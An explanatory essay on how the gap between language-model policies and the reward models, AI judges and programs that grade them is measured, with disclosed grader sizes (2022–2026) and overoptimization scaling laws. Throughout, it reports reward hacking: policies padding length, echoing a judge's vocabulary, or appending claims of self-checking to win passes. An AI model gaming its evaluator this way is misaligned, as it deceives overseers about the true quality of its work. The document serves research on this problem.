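# Will the gap between AI policies and the evaluators that grade them widen or narrow?

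## What is the gap between a policy and its evaluator?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and complete tasks, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something grades the answer, and the training procedure changes the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*. The *evaluator* is whatever supplies the grade, which can be another neural network, a program or a person. The procedure relies only on the grade, so errors in the grade pass into the policy. The *gap* is how far the policy's ability exceeds the evaluator's ability to grade it. Whether the gap is growing depends a good deal on how one measures it.

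### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training as a loop. For each prompt in a batch drawn from a data set, the policy writes one or more answers, and the evaluator gives each answer a numerical score. An optimizer then uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters, the numerical weights that determine what it writes. The loop repeats with the next batch, and a run may go through thousands or millions of batches.

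Each adjustment has the same simple form:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer it just wrote, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change to the policy that raises this probability fastest. Ψ is a number derived from the grade. A positive Ψ makes the answer more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

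*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one common way to compute Ψ, called group relative policy optimization. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and Ψ for each answer is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy answers a sum four times, and the evaluator scores two answers 1 and two answers 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the values of Ψ are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the answers scored 1 is in fact wrong and the evaluator missed the error, that answer still gets +1, the same weight as the correct one.

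### Three kinds of evaluator

A *reward model* is a neural network trained on examples to score outputs. The examples are usually comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The network gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability.

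An *AI judge* is a language model that grades in words, usually because it has been prompted to. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) showed judges a mathematics problem and a proposed solution and asked: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward depended on how much weight the judge put on "Yes" relative to "No". A judge with 7 billion parameters passed one solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1, although its last line gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Some developers also train *generative reward models* specifically to deliver verdicts as text, with or without written reasoning first.

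A *verifiable reward* comes from a program, such as an answer check, a test suite for software or a proof checker. A policy asked to compute 5 + 8 + 28 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 41 and 0 otherwise. The program must first find the final answer in the policy's output, so such rewards typically require a fixed format and often include a separate term for following it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

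None of the three evaluators measures exactly what the developer wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness in each. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number. An AI judge has the biases of the model behind it. An answer check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as high as a proof.

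### How training goes wrong

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward through the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. In the standard example, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), people tend to prefer longer answers in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy learns to write needlessly long answers. This can happen even if the policy has no notion of an evaluator, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Rewriting a model's prompt can have the same effect without changing its parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

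*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the evaluator's score still rises while true quality falls. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics against a *frozen* judge, which they did not update as the policy changed. When the judge graded alone, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. With an answer checker as the evaluator, the same policy reached about 77%. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores better with the evaluator even on new prompts, but the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

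An experimenter can see this only with a second, more trusted grader, called a *gold evaluator*. Kenton and colleagues used reference answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first careful measurement of the effect, used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

How far training has moved a policy from its starting point is a separate quantity, usually measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the old one. If a policy used to answer "yes" to a question half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Developers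 often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point and limits overoptimization.

### Size, skill and exploitability

People who say that evaluators are falling behind may have any of three things in mind.

One way to measure the gap is by size, meaning the number of parameters in each model, the amount of data used to train it, or the computation needed to train and run it. Parameters are the easiest to count, at least where a developer publishes them, but they are a poor guide on their own. For example, a program that grades sums by comparing two numbers makes no errors, yet it has no learned parameters.

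Another is skill, meaning how well each does its job. The policy's job is to answer, so a natural score is its accuracy, the share of problems it gets right. The evaluator's job is to tell good answers from bad. Its skill can be measured by *static accuracy*, the share of correct verdicts on a fixed test set that no policy is training against, or by *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yang and colleagues also evaluate the policy's capability and the fidelity of its feedback separately, which is sensible because either can improve without the other.

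The last is exploitability, which is how much reward the policy can gain from the evaluator's errors. Wahi defines this as the average score that the evaluator gives to a policy's answers minus the average score they deserve. A positive difference does not prove hacking. An evaluator that adds 0.2 to the score each answer deserves still ranks all answers correctly, so training against it does no harm. To detect hacking, one therefore looks at how much the overestimate grows during training.

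The gap can also mean either the largest overestimate that any policy could obtain or the one that a particular training run finds, and these can differ. Wahi works through a small case with five possible answers and two faulty evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible overestimate is 0.9 under both. The first evaluator overrates answers that the policy rarely gives at the start, and a search of limited reach ends with a score of 0.79 for work worth 0.60. The second overrates the most common answer, and the same kind of search ends with a score of 0.87 for work worth 0.04.

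A policy's distance from its starting point does not determine the size of the gap either. Suppose a policy starts by choosing equally among three worthless answers, and the evaluator wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. If training raises the first answer to 70% and lowers the others to 15% each, the policy moves 0.28 nats and the overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. If training raises the second answer to 40% and lowers only the third, the policy moves just 0.013 nats, but the overestimate rises to 0.40. Wahi derives a limit on this growth. When scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, the overestimate can grow by at most 2√(KL/2), where KL is the distance in nats. The limit is 0.2 at 0.02 nats, but it soon becomes too loose to be useful. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 6 nats, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use, and at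 that distance the limit is 3.4, which is more than the overestimate could grow on a scale from 0 to 1.

The three readings can lead to different conclusions, as an invented example shows. A laboratory trains two generations of a policy on mathematics problems, each against its own AI judge. At the start of each run, the judge passes about as many answers as are correct.

| | First generation | Second generation | Gap |
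|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, policy and judge | 10 billion and 5 billion | 40 billion and 10 billion | |
| Policy size divided by judge size | 2 | 4 | widens |
| Policy accuracy before training | 0.50 | 0.60 | |
| Judge AUC before training | 0.80 | 0.95 | narrows (skill) |
| Answers that the judge passes after training | 70% | 95% | |
| Answers that are correct after training | 60% | 65% | |
| Overestimate | 10 points | 30 points | widens |

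The second judge grades ordinary answers much better than the first, but it passes nearly any solution that ends with a paragraph claiming to have checked the result. Before training, only one answer in a thousand has such a paragraph, so this flaw barely affects the AUC. Training then makes the paragraph common, and the judge overestimates how many answers are correct. If the laboratory replaces this judge with a short program and a correct answer key, the gap in size between the policy and its evaluator becomes as wide as it could be, but the overestimate nearly disappears.

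The size gap and the amount of exploitation also diverge in real measurements. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same reward model. The difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both policies, so a fivefold increase in the size gap barely changed exploitation.

### A worked measure of skill

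Accuracy and AUC are both numbers between 0 and 1, but simple subtraction treats a step from 0.50 to 0.51 like a step from 0.98 to 0.99, although the latter removes half of the remaining errors. The logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches the ends of the scale. The first step is then worth 0.04 and the second 0.70. Wang uses it to compare judge and policy before training begins, in an experiment on whether this difference predicts how soon and how badly training corrupts the judge's verdicts:

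evaluator lead = logit(judge AUC) − logit(policy accuracy)

Wang calls it the "capability gap". The name "evaluator lead" is less likely to be misread, because a larger number means the evaluator is further ahead.

With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 3 billion, the judge's AUC was 0.844 and the policy's accuracy was 0.33. The judge's odds are 0.844/0.156 = 5.41, with logarithm 1.69, and the policy's are 0.33/0.67 = 0.49, with logarithm −0.71, so the judge's lead is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. With a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a judge of 7 billion, the AUC was 0.873 and the accuracy 0.61, which gives a lead of 1.93 − 0.45, or about 1.49 (the rounded inputs yield 1.48). The second judge grades better than the first, but its lead is smaller because the two policies differ by more than the two judges do. In the invented laboratory, the lead rises from 1.39 to 2.54.

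The two terms measure different tasks, so a lead of zero does not mean that the judge and policy are equally capable. A judge that grades by coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a logit of 0, which gives it a lead of 0.71 over a policy with an accuracy of 0.33, even though its grades are random. One can compare the lead of one pair with the lead of another on the same problems, but even then, a judge's AUC depends on whose answers it is grading. Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger policy's, so its lead fell from 2.40 to 0.99 partly because the answers were better and partly because the judge graded them less well.

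The alternative is to have the judge solve the problems itself. Both models then take the same test, so a gap of zero does mean they solve problems equally well. Kenton and colleagues did this with their judge, which solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. But in training a judge grades answers, and a model may be better at grading than at solving. In Wang's experiment, one judge solved slightly fewer problems than another (58.5% against 60.5%) but had a slightly higher AUC on the same policy's answers (0.702 against 0.677). These differences are too small to prove much, but they are a reason to report both the solving and grading figures where both exist.

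### What would count as widening or narrowing

If the gap means a difference in size, it widens when policies grow by a larger factor than their evaluators and narrows when they grow by a smaller one. Parameters, data and computation need to be compared separately, because a judge that writes out long reasoning before each verdict can have fewer parameters than the policy and still use more computation to grade an answer than the policy used to produce it.

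For skill, the gap widens if the evaluator lead falls from one generation of models to the next on comparable problems, or if the judge's own solving rate drops further behind the policy's. It narrows if the lead rises or the judge catches up as a solver. The gap can widen even while the evaluator improves every year, so a rise in the evaluator's static accuracy doesn't show whether the gap is narrowing, because static accuracy doesn't measure the policy.

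Exploitability widens the gap when the evaluator overestimates the policy's work by more than it used to after a comparable amount of training, or reaches the same overestimate sooner. It narrows the gap when the overestimate shrinks or comes later. The amount of training must be comparable because a policy trained longer against an unchanged evaluator will often find more of its errors, so two runs of unequal length are weak evidence about the evaluators.

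Exploitability matters most because it directly affects what the policy learns. Size and skill matter mainly as predictors of it. Exploitability is also the hardest of the three to observe, because measuring it requires a gold evaluator, and a developer who had a good one for the task would train against it. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because the answers are known. Long research reports and advice have no answer key, so size and skill may be all that anyone can measure for them.

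## How large are evaluators beside the policies they grade?

The best-known early figures come from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Its largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, so the policy was about 29 times as large. OpenAI used the same reward model for smaller policies, including one with 1.3 billion parameters, so the evaluator was sometimes larger than the policy. OpenAI did not use a reward model with 175 billion parameters because training one had proved unstable and running one would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning.

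A year later, Meta trained Llama 2 with reward models as large as the policy. It trained one for helpfulness and another for safety, starting both from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model, at up to 70 billion parameters. Meta reasoned that a reward model needs the same knowledge as the policy, because otherwise it may reward confident false claims that it cannot detect. Meta also kept collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrained the reward models between rounds of training.

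Newer models need two size figures because most of the large ones are *mixtures of experts*, networks divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, but it uses only 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so only about 32 billion parameters are active. The total limits how much a model can store, and the active count roughly determines the computation per token.

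Learned evaluators also no longer grade everything. The software company JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 models with reinforcement learning only on prompts whose answers a program could check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. Larger laboratories use programs to grade much of their mathematics and code, and models to grade essays, advice and other open-ended answers. Developers have disclosed four kinds of grader for open-ended answers: a smaller separate model, the policy itself or a copy of it, the previous generation of model, and a stronger model from another company.

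### A smaller separate grader

A small grader like InstructGPT's takes little compute to run, and a laboratory can train it purely to grade. But if the next policy is three times as large and the grader stays the same size, the ratio of policy size to grader size triples. Keeping that ratio constant means training and running a larger grader each time the policy grows.

Separate graders are still in use, but their sizes are now harder to find. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes the flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai, lists written rules, outcome reward models (which give a finished answer a single score) and generative reward models. Outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but policies hack them more easily than generative reward models, whose scores vary more. In mathematics, science and code, Z.ai also assigned a judge model or evaluation system to each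 domain and data source. The paper does not include the size of any of these graders or whether Z.ai updated them during training.

### The policy as its own grader

Moonshot had Kimi K2 grade its own open-ended answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several answers to a prompt as the actor, then ranks them as the critic by comparing pairs against *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Some rubrics set out the assistant's basic values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of prompt.

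Moonshot first used preference data, partly public and partly its own, to teach K2 to judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating this critic on the policy's fresh answers to problems that a program could check. The hope is that as the critic gets better at recognising correct mathematics and code, it will also get better at judging essays. That is plausible, but the method depends on it, because no program corrects the critic's verdicts on essays. Moonshot's report does not specify whether the policy and critic still share a single set of weights throughout training.

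DeepSeek's V4 models use the same network to write answers and to grade them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek had already combined a generator and a verifier for mathematical proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. For V4 it dropped reward models that output only a number, and needed few human annotations. It trained separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. Any grading errors could therefore reach the final model through the specialists.

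When a policy and its grader share weights, they are the same size however large the policy becomes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as its predecessor V3.2, and its grader is just as large. The skill gap can still change, because a network may improve faster at writing answers than at judging them. The policy and grader probably also share blind spots, so the network may well miss errors when grading that it missed when writing. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust, but does not report how much reward the policy gains through grading errors.

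A frozen copy of the policy also starts at a ratio of 1, but it does not learn. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), to write research plans. A frozen copy of the initial model graded the plans. Only the policy improved, so any skill gap between the two had to open during the run. A laboratory can close the gap by using a copy of the trained policy as the new grader, but the next run will open it again.

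The frozen grader was useful because it had information that the policy lacked. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read the published paper behind each research goal and wrote 15 grading items, and Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet cut these to 10. For each item, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the plan violated, and the plan got credit for the item only if it violated none. In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, the experts preferred the trained model's plans to the initial model's for 70% of research goals. The grader still had exploitable weaknesses. In early runs the plans became much longer, because a longer plan touches on more rubric items and AI judges tend to favour length, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a strict length limit.

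### The previous generation

A laboratory can also use its previous model to grade the next one. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on K2 and, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), used K2 to check the new model's answers to visual puzzles. The two language networks are the same size, so the ratio of grader size to policy size was about 1. For general tasks, Moonshot graded K2.5 with generative reward models, using several alternative rubrics to reduce reward hacking. The report does not give the sizes of these reward models.

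For Qwen3 in 2025, Alibaba used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to grade the new model's answers against reference answers where they existed. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest. The largest Qwen3 policy has 235 billion parameters, 3.3 times as many as the older grader, but it uses only 22 billion of them for each token. The older grader uses all 72 billion, so it does more computation per token than the policy.

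In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they expect current AI systems to provide the reward signal for training the next generation, and called this their "current best-guess model" of AI development. One reason is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which people cannot grade quickly enough. Another is that even in coding, tests do not capture some qualities, such as maintainability. People would design the grading rules and audit the results instead of grading the answers. The forecast gives no model sizes and does not describe how Google trains its models now.

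If each model is graded by its predecessor, the size gap depends on how much models grow between generations. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced Moonshot's next flagship in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. That is 2.7 times the total and 3.3 times the active count of K2, released a year earlier. The abstract mentions reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains but does not identify the graders. If K2.5 had graded K3, the policy would have had 2.7 times as many total parameters as its evaluator. That ratio would stay constant if the laboratory's models grew by the same factor every generation, so the gap would widen only if the growth factor increased.

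### A stronger model from another company

Developers behind the frontier can use a leading developer's stronger model without paying for it to grade every answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a rubric for each training prompt in advance, then reused that rubric for every answer to the prompt. An open Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, graded each answer against the rubric and for overall quality, while programs checked requirements such as length. One of the policies, Qwen3-4B, had about a ninth as many parameters as the Alibaba judge.

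Stronger models can also help train the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models score sample answers on each criterion of a rubric, and kept the median score. It then used reinforcement learning to train a moderately sized grader to reproduce these medians, and this grader graded the policy. The grader gains some of the frontier models' judgement, at least for answers like the ones it learned from, and needs little enough compute to run throughout training. Z.ai used outside models differently for GLM-5, looking for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve.

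Only a company that trails the leader can use a competitor's stronger model as a grader. Moonshot is in this position, since by its own account Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company with the strongest model must rely on people, programs and its own models. A follower can therefore have an evaluator that is well ahead of its policy, but it loses this advantage as it catches up, so success with borrowed graders is weak evidence about whether evaluators can keep up at the frontier.

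### When a borrowed reward model fails

Even a follower may not be able to use the best reward model it can find. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that suited the policy, including some with modest benchmark scores, raised its average to around 60. But reward models of a different *lineage*, meaning they were built from a different starting model than the policy, often failed to improve it, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point did not remove the difference.

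Even a small difference in lineage between the reward model and the policy could lower results. In one mismatched pair, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct graded a Tulu policy. The 8-billion-parameter versions of both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not try more distant pairings because they tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used to train the policy. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the finished model. This limits how far a laboratory can close the gap by buying a stronger grader, since it would have to rebuild the grader on its own model.

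The same limit may not apply to AI judges. Weng and colleagues used their Qwen judge to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a policy from Z.ai, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 71.9. That gain of 8.0 points is within the range for the three policies with Qwen ancestry, which gained between 4.7 and 8.7. They did not train the same policy under a GLM judge, which might have produced a larger gain. But crossing lineages did not prevent learning when the judge was a general language model with an explicit rubric. For now, the lineage finding is a stronger reason to avoid borrowing a reward model that outputs only a number than to avoid borrowing an AI judge.

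### The disclosed record from 2022 to 2026

The table gives total parameters, with active parameters in parentheses where they differ.

| Date | Policy | Evaluator of open-ended answers | Policy size divided by evaluator size | Updated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Separate reward model, 6 billion | 29 | No |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Two reward models built from the chat model, 70 billion each | 1 | Between rounds |
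| May 2025 | Qwen3, 235 billion (22 billion) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 72 billion, where a reference answer existed | 3.3 | No |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | K2 as critic | 1 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion (3 billion), for research plans | Frozen copy of the initial policy | 1 | No |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | K2 for visual puzzles; others of unstated size | 1 for the puzzles | Not stated |
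| February 2026 | GLM-5, 744 billion (40 billion) | Outcome and generative reward models of unstated size | Unknown | Not stated |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | The policy itself | 1 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 35 billion (3 billion) | 0.1 | No |

Among the large models, the size gap was far smaller in 2026 than in 2022, but it did not shrink steadily. Llama 2 had already reached a ratio of 1 in 2023, and the known ratios since then have been between 1 and about 3. The later cases are few, and the large ones all come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights. Research projects often use equal sizes too. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) pairs 4-billion-parameter judges with policies of the same size.

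Developers now publish less about their evaluators' training data. OpenAI disclosed how many prompts it used for InstructGPT's reward model, and Meta reported collecting more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. The reports on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 mention preference data and human annotations without giving amounts, and Weng and colleagues used no human preferences. One reason may be that a grader built from the policy inherits the policy's general training, which was 15 trillion tokens for K2 and 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. InstructGPT's reward model needed about a twenty-ninth as much computation per token as the largest policy, while a grader that shares the policy's weights needs the same amount. Reports on the newer reward systems do not give the total computation used for grading.

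Models of equal size can differ in skill, particularly across generations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than half as many as V3.2, yet its base model beats the older one on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. When Weng and colleagues tested two judges on the benchmark from Malik and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.3 and the slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from the next generation, scored 80.0. Adding rubrics and programmatic checks raised the older model's score to 78.1 without changing its size. The parameter ratios in the table therefore don't measure the skill gap.

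They also leave out the companies with the strongest policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost no evaluator sizes or grading budgets for their current models, and rarely publish policy sizes. Outsiders cannot calculate the ratio for any of their flagships, so they cannot tell whether these companies have also moved towards graders as large as the policy.

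## How much must an evaluator grow to withstand more optimization?

How large an evaluator needs to be depends on how far training optimizes a policy against it, so published model sizes alone can't answer the question. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before true quality falls, and how that point moves as the reward model grows. A law published in September 2026 also accounts for the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Together, these results give a rough estimate of how much an evaluator must grow to withstand more optimization.

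### A gold evaluator in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and methods, with GPT-3 models as policies. Their gold evaluator was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, because human labels would have cost too much. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion, so it was 400 times the size of the smallest proxy and less than half the size of the largest.

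They optimized against each proxy in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without changing the policy. The kept answers diverge from the policy's ordinary ones by ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The second was reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty, where the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

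One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, as scored by a proxy with 12 million parameters, was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one, a pothole, scored well with both evaluators. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers increases.

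### Two curves and their peaks

A short formula fits the average gold score R for each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is zero for the starting policy. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance early on, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

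The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gold score there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gold score there is b exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n has lost its whole gain by d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gain more slowly, and has lost all of it by about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

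Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a formula fitted after seeing all the data. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms, and it cannot be right near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinite slope.

The formulas also show that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

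Gao and colleagues link a and b to different kinds of error. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score. Then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of any increase in the proxy score is real. Such noise makes optimization less efficient, which affects a, but it can never make the true score fall. They attribute that fall, and therefore b, mostly to errors on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a preference for length may do harm only once an optimized policy writes longer answers than any in that data.

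### What a larger reward model buys

For best-of-n, both *a* and *b* changed smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of *a* for all proxy sizes and let only *b* fall. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed the constants by about the same amount.

As an invented example for reinforcement learning, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.50 for a reward model with 10 million parameters. Suppose also that b falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in parameters.

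| Reward model parameters | b | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 100 million | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 10 billion | 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 |

In this example, a reward model ten times as large withstands 1.6 to 2 times as much divergence, and the best achievable score rises by 12% to 25%. The exact figures depend on the invented constants, but robustness grows much more slowly than the evaluator's size.

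The example also shows why nobody should extrapolate such a trend very far. If b kept falling in equal steps, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then allow unlimited optimization. That is at least conceivable in the experiment, because the gold evaluator was a network of only 6 billion parameters, and a proxy that copied it perfectly would have no errors to exploit. But we know of no size at which a reward model would match what people actually want.

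### More comparisons, or a larger policy

To study the effect of data, Gao and colleagues held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the trends in a and b were less clean than they had been with proxy size. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

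Larger proxies generally improved faster beyond the threshold, but they did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass it. Gao and colleagues note that the latter result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. Wang applies that caveat to their result on policy size, but they applied it only to the data threshold.

The policy-size result has a different weakness, because it rests on only two sizes. The overestimate was almost equal for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which were 100 and 500 times as large as the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a better gold score and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though one might expect the larger policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. In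 a post about the work, Gao and colleagues call this "very preliminary evidence".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar with newer models. It trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini checking their answers against rubrics. A panel of three much stronger models then reviewed the results. The larger policies did better with the panel. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. The larger policies were therefore about as prone to hacking this weak evaluator as the smaller ones.

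These results weaken the simple argument that evaluators must grow because policies do, but they cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle it. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents can exploit a faulty reward more, and that this exploitation sometimes jumps suddenly. A comparison of two or three sizes could easily miss such a jump.

### A law for data and divergence

Gao and colleagues left open how performance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

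√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence budget, the KL divergence that the optimized policy may spend. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit.

The law comes from a deliberately simple model with a large stock of possible answers, whose true scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is relevant. A data set contains M comparisons, each showing which of two answers is better. The policy then chooses one relevant answer.

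The argument has two halves. In the first, a policy chosen without information about the scores gets the average, and a policy within K nats of it can beat the average by at most σ√(2K). This explains the square root of the KL divergence in the earlier curves. In the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws lies at most σ√(2 ln m) above the average, to a close approximation. This limit grows very slowly, from 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws to 4.3 for 10,000.

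Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the limit can't be tightened by more than that factor. Random errors in the comparisons change the constant but not the form of the law.

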